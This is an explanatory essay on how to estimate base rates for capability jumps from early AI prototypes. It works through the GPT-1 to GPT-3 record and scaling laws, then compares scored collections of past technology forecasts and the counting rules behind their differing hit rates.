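# Base rates for predicting capability jumps from early AI prototypes

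## What it means to call an early system a "GPT-1"

People who work on AI often expect a system that barely works today to work very well within a few years. The clearest published statement of this expectation is in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026), which describes The AI Scientist, a program that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues concede that the program cannot yet meet the standards of the leading conferences. But they write that once something starts to work in machine learning, even with flaws, it often takes only a few years of greater scale, better core models and better techniques before "the capabilities of a system become surprising and can exceed human performance levels".

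People often compare early systems to GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text. Two years later, OpenAI had GPT-3, a much larger model of nearly the same design, which could write fluent prose and attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. Someone who calls a new system "a GPT-1" means that it is about as good at its job as language models were in 2018, and expects similar improvement to follow.

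Roboticists are especially fond of the label and apply it loosely. The team at Physical Intelligence, which is building one model to control many kinds of robot, describes its work as the GPT-1 moment for robotics, according to Y Combinator's April podcast episode *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026). The same year, Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chip maker Nvidia, claimed a "GPT-2 moment" for robots that generate a few seconds of video of the future before they act. humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026), which reports his talks, ends by saying that robotics is "like LLMs in 2020", the year of GPT-3 on Fan's own timeline. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* is about machines that struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables. There is no common scale for rating a robot as a GPT-1 or a GPT-2, so the number mainly reflects how much improvement the speaker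 expects.

### Prototypes, jumps and scale

A prototype, or proof of concept, is the first system to do a task. It works unreliably or only in a narrow setting, but it shows that the task can be done. A capability jump is an improvement within a few years that is large enough to change what people can use a system for. For example, a translation program makes a capability jump if it goes from being a novelty to being reliable enough for a hotel's front desk.

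How large a jump looks depends a lot on the measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a single scale of estimated capability. On that scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored about 1 unit above GPT-4. Yet many people had found the step to GPT-4 more impressive, possibly because OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the later gain gradually. Such impressions are unreliable, and any count of past jumps has to state which measure it uses.

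The scaling analogy is the inference that a prototype will improve with more compute, data and model size, as the GPT series did. The theory behind it is what the essayist Gwern calls the scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience at a scale that is still out of reach, and networks will keep getting more intelligent as computing power brings that scale closer. Someone who firmly accepts this has little need for past cases, since the hypothesis already covers robots and video as well as text, but anyone else needs to know how often the inference has been correct.

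Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models of the GPT type a common approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 million parameters and 1 billion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text take a hundred times the compute.

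This formula does not apply to every prototype. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents that learn by acting in an environment. Their networks do not fit the assumption behind the factor of six, so the paper uses C = MD instead, where M is the number of training operations per observed frame and D is the number of frames. Even "a hundred times more compute" therefore has to be worked out again when the system is not a language model.

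Loss is a model's average prediction error on text or other data, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another measure, to model size, data or training compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, this relationship has held while model size grew by a factor of a million, but scaling laws are patterns observed so far and may break down at untested scales. Scaling laws also predict technical measures such as loss, and performance on downstream tasks, meaning tasks people care about such as answering questions or writing code, may not rise as smoothly as loss falls.

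A scaling law also differs from a scaling analogy in that the law, like any trend line, rests on many measurements of the same kind of system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a fair case for extrapolating trend lines, on the grounds that the method did reasonably well for Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and that several independent trends can be checked against one another. A new prototype supplies only one point, and any number of curves pass through it. Someone using the scaling analogy chooses among those curves by assuming the slope seen in language models.

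### Four claims in one comparison

Calling a system a GPT-1 packs together four claims:

1. The system will improve.
2. The gain will be large, a capability jump.
3. It will come within a stated time.
4. Scale will cause it.

Lu and colleagues make all of these claims with some care. They write "often", say that systems can pass human level without promising that they will, and include better techniques alongside scale among the causes. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of them work, is bolder in its announcement of the paper. It calls the pattern "a clear trend", says a new capability becomes superhuman "surprisingly soon", and omits techniques from the causes, naming only scale and better core models. Supporting that version would require a much better record of past cases.

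Improvement is the easiest of these things to predict, because most programs get better if people keep working on them. A robot that goes from folding a shirt correctly in six attempts out of ten to seven out of ten over three years has improved, but it is still too unreliable for a laundry to buy. A forecast of a jump would have been wrong in this case, even though a forecast of progress would have been right.

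A large gain can also arrive late. In January 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. A year later, a company press release quoted him as saying that the moment was here, while in his keynote he said "nearly here" (Fortune, 2026). Huang may turn out to be right about the size of the change, but "around the corner" gives no date, so the forecast can't be counted as a hit or a miss until someone attaches a year to it.

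The claim about cause is the one people most often leave unexamined. It matters for planning because a company can budget for the chips and data needed to scale, but nobody can schedule a new idea. Sharon Goldman, who wrote the *Fortune* piece, points out that the kind of model under ChatGPT had existed for several years before ChatGPT became popular, and she credits the user experience for much of what followed. She doubts that faster progress in AI is enough to get robots past their problems with hardware, sensors and safety. Here the jump in use could be real, and even arrive on time, with scale only part of the explanation.

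Scaling can also improve a model without lastingly changing what people use. GPT-4.5 made technical gains consistent with scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this as a sign that more scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value.

In robotics the causal claim breaks up further. Jin (2026), in slides for a talk in May, describes what he calls the field's prevailing bet. Larger models, more robot data and more compute should broaden the range of tasks robots can do. A strong general model should then make it easier to adapt a robot to a particular job, with less data. Further scaling should improve reasoning enough for long stretches of autonomous work. The first of these expectations could hold while the last fails. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the earlier edition of the same review, experts already disagreed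 about something close to the last expectation, namely whether scaling, which had often overcome the limits of previous systems, would also fix AI's unreliability in the physical world and on long computer tasks.

Lack of data is one reason to doubt that the GPT slope transfers to robotics. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder explains that adding more text worked for language models because, once researchers had removed duplicates, almost every new web page contained something the model had not seen, so it kept learning instead of memorising. Robots have no comparable store of data. Fan observes that people steering a robot can record at most 24 hours of training data a day, and in practice record about three. He proposes training on video of humans instead. Vedder expects robot learning to "go the way of LLMs", through large-scale imitation followed by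 practice in simulation. They may be right, but the forecast then depends on these substitutes working, whereas GPT-1 did not need a substitute for its training data.

Because the comparison holds only if all four claims hold, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of prototypes improve, that half of those make a large gain, that 40% of the large gains come within three years, and that scale is the main cause of 70% of those. The whole package then comes true for

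0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

or about 13% of prototypes. A listener who thinks "of course it will improve" and accepts the rest along with it has overestimated the odds by a factor of seven.

### Why a list of successes gives no base rate

A forecaster needs base rates to replace invented figures with real ones. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted outcome occurred, and the reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Each of the four claims names a different outcome, so each needs its own count. Lu and colleagues say "often" but give no count. They do acknowledge that AI systems are easy to fool and state falsehoods with confidence, and that both weaknesses have proved surprisingly hard to remove despite progress. But a few examples, whether of success or failure, don't yield a rate.

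Suppose laboratories around the world present 120 prototypes in one year, and 12 of them make a capability jump within five years. The base rate is 10%. A writer then lists that year's prototypes from memory. She remembers all 12 successes, because people use them every day. Of the other 108, she remembers only three, which failed in public.

| | Made a jump | Did not | Share that made a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
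| All prototypes | 12 | 108 | 10% |
| Prototypes the writer remembers | 12 | 3 | 80% |

Every entry on her list is accurate, but the rate she would draw from it is eight times too high. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when cases get noticed because of how they turned out. A longer list does not help, because after ten such years she will have collected 120 successes and forgotten 1,050 failures. A sceptic who remembers only the failures will get a rate that is too low for the same reason.

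The example also shows why it is a mistake to dismiss a prototype's flaws, as people often do, because GPT-1 had flaws too. Suppose all 12 successes began with clear flaws, as did 100 of the 108 others. Of the 112 systems with flawed starts, 12 succeeded, or just under 11%. The success rate for all 120 systems is 10%, so a forecaster learns almost nothing about a new prototype's chances from the fact that it is flawed.

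Selecting systems by the name "GPT-1" can introduce survivorship bias, because people may apply the name late. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the company's first Sora video generator "the GPT-1 moment for video" nineteen months after that model appeared, on the day OpenAI released its successor. A prototype with no successor is unlikely to get the name, so a survey of systems that have it would mostly cover prototypes that led to something. A survey can avoid this by using a list drawn up before the outcomes were known and following every entry on it.

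Even with a complete list, the base rate depends on the time limit and on which prototypes are counted. If engineers are still working on 40 of the 108 prototypes that have made no jump, the rate within five years is still 10%, but the rate at which prototypes *ever* make a jump could be anything from 10% to 43%, depending on how many of those 40 succeed. If 30 of the 120 prototypes came from laboratories with the money to scale them up, and nine of the 12 successes were among these, the base rate is 30% for well-funded prototypes and about 3% for the rest.

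The AI Scientist belongs to several such classes. It is a machine-learning prototype, an application that runs on other companies' language models, and an attempt to automate science, a line of work that Lu and colleagues trace back to programs of the 1970s. These classes may have different base rates, and a forecaster can't determine from the system alone which one to use.

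## The record from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and the assumptions a comparison carries

Every scaling analogy rests on one past case, the improvement of OpenAI's language models between 2018 and 2020. OpenAI documented it in three papers. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, June 2018) introduced GPT-1, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) GPT-2, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) GPT-3. The papers contain enough detail to work out how fast the models grew and how much of the improvement was predictable.

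### How much the models grew

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2018 | early 2019 | May 2020 | 23 months |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 1,500 times |
| Different tokens of text | about 1 billion | about 10 billion | about 240 billion | about 240 times |
| Tokens processed, with repeats | about 100 billion | about 200 billion | 300 billion | about 3 times |
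| Training compute (FLOP) | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 4,500 times |

The GPT-3 figures are the firmest, because OpenAI published its own calculation. The others need some estimation. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, a collection about as large as a standard dataset of one billion words, and went through it 100 times. If one word counts as one token, the rule C = 6ND gives

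6 × (1.17 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

OpenAI reported training GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text but gave no token count. A larger dataset that OpenAI collected in the same way had 23 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes, which suggests about 10 billion tokens for GPT-2's 40 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's training compute at "tens of petaflop/s-days", and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate in the table is a little over 20 petaflop/s-days, which could be wrong by a factor of a few. With that estimate, compute grew about 30-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and about 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

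The number of tokens processed only tripled from GPT-1 to GPT-3, so nearly all the growth in compute came from making the model bigger. The text also became more varied. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on the same books a hundred times, but it had so much web text for GPT-3 that training used less than half of the largest collection.

A 4,500-fold increase in 23 months means compute doubled about every two months. Chips improve far too slowly to account for that, so most of the increase must have come from OpenAI using many more chips, which was a spending decision.

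### What each model could do

GPT-1 needed a second round of training, called fine-tuning, on labelled examples of each task. After fine-tuning, it achieved the best published results on 9 of 12 language tasks. For example, it picked the right ending for 86.5% of short stories, compared with 77.6% for the previous best system.

OpenAI used GPT-2 to test whether a model could do tasks without fine-tuning. A user could get a summary by typing "TL;DR:" after an article, but the summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from it. The model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues called its performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice.

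GPT-3 could often pick up a task from examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 of them. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes it as mostly absent in GPT-2. The gains were large on many tests:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, F1 score) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
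| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |

GPT-2's prompts for the factual questions and the translations also included examples, so the last column is the fairer comparison for those two rows. GPT-3 could also add two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy. When people had to say whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

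On other tasks GPT-3 stayed near chance. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. On the first two of three rounds of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 36.8% and 34.0%, where guessing gives about 33%. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards. Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is badly suited to this.

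The jump looks very different if one compares GPT-3 with the fine-tuned GPT-1. On the short stories, GPT-3 scored 87.7% with examples, about one point better than GPT-1. On reading questions from high school exams, it scored 46.8%, below GPT-1's 57.4%. A forecaster who had tracked the best score on these two tests would therefore have seen almost no benefit from 4,500 times the compute. Those scores do not show the capability jump, which was that users no longer needed to collect thousands of labelled examples and retrain the model for every task.

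There is also good experimental evidence that scale caused much of the improvement, and few prototypes in other fields will have evidence like it. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters (about the size of GPT-1) to 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size. People could identify the smallest model's news articles as machine-written 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the largest model's.

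Some of GPT-3's improvement in translation over GPT-2 came from a different choice of training data rather than from scale. OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. It kept other languages in GPT-3's training text, where they made up 7% of the words.

### What a forecaster could have known

In June 2018, GPT-1 gave forecasters very little to extrapolate from. Radford and colleagues had trained it at a single size, so nobody could plot performance against size. They found that it steadily improved at several tasks during training, before any fine-tuning, which hinted that predicting text teaches other skills. But it was not obvious that GPT-1 was the most promising prototype. According to a retrospective titled *GPT-1*, a rival called BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap, beat it on a standard set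 of language tasks four months later.

By early 2019, a forecaster had four data points, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the scores were 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. A straight line through the first and last scores gains about 15 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 95% at GPT-3's size. A more careful forecaster would have noticed that the gains were shrinking, and a line through only the last two scores reaches 84% at that size.

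GPT-3 scored 76% without examples in the prompt, so both forecasts were right that scaling would help but too optimistic about how much. The comparison is rough because GPT-2's scores benefited from a filter that removed unlikely final words. GPT-3 reached 86% with examples in the prompt, but the 2019 curve did not measure performance with examples.

The next piece of evidence came in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. They mostly trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind all the GPT models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found that loss falls as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in scale reduces it by the same percentage. For training compute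 the fitted law is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C is measured in petaflop/s-days. The law assumes that developers have enough data and divide the compute well between model size and length of training. (Researchers revised the advice on how to divide it in 2022.) Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%.

The law predicts losses of about 2.27 for GPT-2, using about 23 petaflop/s-days of compute, and 1.76 for GPT-3, using 3,640. A loss of L means that the model gives the correct next token an average probability of e^(−L) (strictly, a geometric mean), so the law implied a rise in that probability from about 10% to about 17%. The exact values depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so they are only a guide to what GPT-3 would achieve on its own data.

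This was a bold extrapolation, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. But Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude of compute and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it. Their paper's contributions list credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, so at least some people at OpenAI made the forecast before the result.

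However, the law predicted loss, not abilities. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to "perform better" and showed that improvement carried over to other kinds of text, but they measured that improvement as loss too. A rise from 10% to 17% doesn't show whether a model can add. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 family, with 13 billion parameters, got half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of every harder kind of arithmetic problem. A forecaster who had seen its results would have been unlikely to guess that a model 13 times larger would get 80% of three-digit additions right. The same fall in loss brought no useful progress at reversing words. Researchers later argued about whether such sudden gains, which they called emergent abilities, are real or depend on the choice of measure.

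Brown and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that learning from examples would improve with scale, as loss had, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. In early 2020, a well-informed forecaster could therefore have been confident about the loss, fairly confident about average scores and mostly ignorant about which tasks would start to work.

### The disagreement in 2020

Some researchers looked at similar evidence and expected the gains from scaling to run out. Brown and colleagues quote one such group, which noted that doubling the size of the best model improved the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points. The group concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

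GPT-3, given no examples, then beat the record by 8 points. It had about ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder, or a little over three doublings, so the gain per doubling was about 2.4 points. The curve showed no sign of flattening further. I think the sceptics read too much into two models that came from different laboratories and differed in more than size.

But the sceptics had a point about what LAMBADA was measuring. A good part of the headline improvement came from adding examples to the prompt, which show the model that the answer has to be exactly one word. With this format, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters outscored the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The format only helped once models were large enough to make use of it.

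The proponents were also more cautious than people who now cite GPT-3 tend to be. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure text prediction was likely to hit limits, and that it would probably need to be combined with other methods, such as learning from human feedback and adding images. They also largely agreed with the sceptics' other main complaint, that language models have no experience of the physical world.

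Outside opinion shifted towards scaling after the results were published. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Their surprise is evidence that the jump was not widely foreseen, though parts of it were foreseeable.

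### A checklist for later prototypes

Six conditions made the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3 possible. One success can't prove that all six were necessary, and a prototype that doesn't meet some of them may still improve by another route. But each unmet condition is a reason to expect a different rate of improvement from that of the GPT models.

1. The training objective keeps absorbing compute. All four sizes of GPT-2 still underfit their training text, meaning that they had not learned everything they could from it, and further training still improved predictions on text held back for testing. A later prototype fails this condition if its objective runs out. An agent that already wins every round of a simple game has nothing more to learn from playing it, and a program that learns to copy doctors' labels on X-rays will also learn their mistakes. Even text prediction has a floor. *Scaling Properties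 of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that an ideal model would still have some loss, because language is partly unpredictable.

2. Suitable data is abundant and cheap. People had already written the web for their own reasons, and Radford and colleagues called this supply "nearly unlimited". OpenAI still had to filter it, cutting 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the joint effect of model size and data shows how much this mattered. It gives a loss of about 3.0 for a model of GPT-1's size with one billion tokens of text. Increasing the parameters 1,500-fold with the same text only lowers this to about 2.8, whereas GPT-3's size and 300 billion tokens together give about 1.7. Robots fail this condition if people have to steer them to produce each hour of data. So does a system that needs a new laboratory experiment for every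 training example.

3. The starting budget is tiny beside what someone could spend. GPT-1 took less than one petaflop/s-day, which left room for 4,500-fold growth in under two years. A prototype that already costs $10 million to train would need $45 billion for the same growth at constant prices. This is a problem for prototypes built on top of the largest existing models, such as The AI Scientist. They can benefit when the underlying model improves, but their developers are starting near the top of the spending curve.

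4. Progress shows on a smooth measure. Loss improved a little with every increase in scale, so OpenAI could see that it was on track long before the models were useful. A prototype fails here if the only measure is whether it completes the whole task. A robot that drops every plate may be getting closer to holding one, but a count of intact plates stays at zero. The measure also has to be related to what users want, and even loss was a poor guide to arithmetic. Nor is there a settled theory that would tell a forecaster where to expect a smooth curve. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar laws for images, video and mathematics, but that it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all.

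5. The architecture needs little change. OpenAI moved some components between GPT-1 and GPT-2, doubled the length of text the model could take in, and for GPT-3 doubled it again and made part of the attention mechanism sparser. The basic design stayed the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that even the proportions of the network hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. This meant that lessons from small models applied to large ones. A prototype fails if it needs a new kind of memory, or a better robotic hand, before more compute can help. It also fails if the next good result comes from a rival design, because the trend measured on the old one may no longer apply.

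6. Someone is willing to pay before the system is useful. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster provided by Microsoft, at a time when its predecessor had little practical use without fine-tuning. The run was so expensive that when the team discovered a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of the training text, it could not afford to train the model again. One participant in the discussion behind the 2021 report compared such projects to large particle accelerators, which need many specialists as well as money. A prototype can meet the first five conditions and still fail this one. For example, the people who would benefit may be too poor to attract an investor, or regulators may forbid the tests that would persuade one.

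A forecaster can check the budget and the data supply as soon as a prototype appears. Checking the objective, the measure and the architecture takes longer, because someone first has to train the system at several sizes. Results for these three would have been missing for GPT-1 in June 2018, so a missing result should not count as a failure. The developers of a new prototype could make the comparison much more informative by training three or four smaller versions and publishing the curve of performance against size.

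## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

Governments, companies and authors were publishing technology forecasts long before GPT-1, and researchers have checked how many came true in several large sets of them. The published hit rates range from 3% to 100%, and much of that range comes from how the graders counted, so they don't provide a ready-made base rate for the scaling analogy, even though they cover hundreds of cases instead of one.

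The forecasts also differ in what they predict. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses the term "technology forecasting" for predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance or rate of diffusion, among other things. Calling a robot a GPT-1 is a forecast about performance, since the robot already exists. A 1967 forecast that people would be able to hibernate by 2000 is about invention. Forecasts about AI alone, such as the yearly predictions in the State of AI Report, are separate and much more recent evidence.

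### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast as "Bingo" (1 point), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts did. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast rated "Okay" by seven judges and "Not Yet" by one averages 2.125 and counts as a miss.

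Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, so the rate for the other fields combined must have been below 45%. This is less encouraging for AI than it may look, because one of the best-rated forecasts on the whole list was "pervasive business use of computers", which could have come true in many different ways.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's grades and examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion calling it very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the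 100 innovations to happen.

He also considers a more charitable reading, in which Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation perhaps a 65 to 90% chance. But the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five (odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%). If the second list was less likely than the first, everything on the first list should have had a probability above 83%. Since 45% of the forecasts were accurate, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading.

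### Larger collections

The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology, graded 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short horizons more accurate than long ones. Expert judgement produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

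Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, as computing forecasts had in Albright's results. Fye et al. could not explain this from their data. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists technology area among the nine attributes that had no significant effect overall, so the advantage could be due to chance.

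Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same firm to study forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, using a procedure Mullins (2018) describes in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Analysts at the firm found 761 usable forecasts in 16 of the documents and could determine the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as a hit if the event occurred no earlier or later than predicted by more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

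By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts were hits, or 35%. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%, and horizon length made no clear difference. The overall rate is uncertain because the analysts reached no verdict on the other 326 usable forecasts. The hit rate would be 20% if all of those were misses and 63% if all were hits.

Many of the misses were wrong only about the date. Mullins removed a few extreme outliers, and of the remaining 423 predicted events, 236 (56%) had happened at some point. 35% is therefore too low an estimate of the chance that a predicted technology ever appears. Events came early about as often as late, as Fye et al. had also found.

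Quantitative trend analysis had a hit rate of 48%, compared with 16% for expert judgement, but the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of the documents the forecasts came from. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report that used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. The trend forecasts came from three documents. Excluding one of them, a NASA report on space, lowers their hit rate to about 37%.

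Mullins's figures also cast doubt on the idea that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen. Only a third of the events that experts forecast had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends. The experts' events that did happen came an average of six years earlier than predicted.

Forecasts about weapons have a much better record. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, including unmanned systems, missiles and electronic warfare. They rated the forecasts' overall accuracy "quite high" by several measures. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

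One possible reason for the high figure is that weapons take a long time to develop. To explain the long horizon, Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten years or more of basic science. Much of what armies would use in 2020 was therefore probably already a concept or a research project in the 1990s, and forecasters who followed military research could have read about it.

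### Science fiction writers and futurists

Other graders have started from people rather than documents. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports a study that he asked Arb Research to carry out on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and not for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of their non-fiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

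| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The scorers also had to guess, decades later, how far each prediction had departed from conventional wisdom. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. The scorers later decided that this had been easier to foresee than they first thought, but Karnofsky disagrees. The last column contains only 17 to 24 predictions per author, so a few changes like this would alter its figures noticeably.

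The software engineer Dan Luu got much lower figures. He picked futurists from Wikipedia's list and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, did best with 10%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read. Luu left out everything Kaku said "may" happen, since those statements can't turn out false.

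Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy rate of 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis broke that figure down as 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct", and cited a list on Wikipedia that Luu also graded. Two other projects that Karnofsky cites gave Kurzweil scores between Luu's and his own. About as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

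Luu blames Kurzweil's misses on extrapolating exponential growth without looking at what was driving it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. Luu's criticism is compatible with the good results for trend analysis in Mullins's study, because the NASA and United Nations forecasters were mostly extending measured series. A new prototype has no such series, so the scaling analogy is closer to Kurzweil's method than to theirs.

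### Why the hit rates are not comparable

The choice of counting rule can change a hit rate a great deal even when the forecasts stay the same:

| Forecasts | Stricter count | More generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Mullins's long-range forecasts | 35% came true near the predicted date | 56% came true at some point |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein together | 37%, counting ambiguous cases as misses | 44%, leaving them out |
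| Nine predictions about software by the engineer Steve Yegge | 50% as written | 78–89% with credit for the right direction |
| The Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% according to Luu | 86% according to Diamandis |

Two collections with hit rates of 35% and 76% could contain equally good forecasts if their graders differed in strictness. Graders have this freedom mostly because forecasts are vaguely worded. In a survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A generous grader could mark it correct because a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while a strict grader could mark it wrong because that computer could only play chess.

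Forecasters can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. He won one of them, a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by only one month. His record is good evidence that bold claims tend to fail, but his method would not identify a big change until it was already very likely.

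A baseline would help with this problem by showing how often an uninformed guesser gets the same questions right. Mullins tried to construct one, assuming that forecasts look 1 to 36 years ahead and that the event falls at random in a 59-year period. A guesser would then score a hit 21% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumed period. With 40 years instead of 59, the guesser would score nearly 30%, not far below the 35% that the real forecasts achieved.

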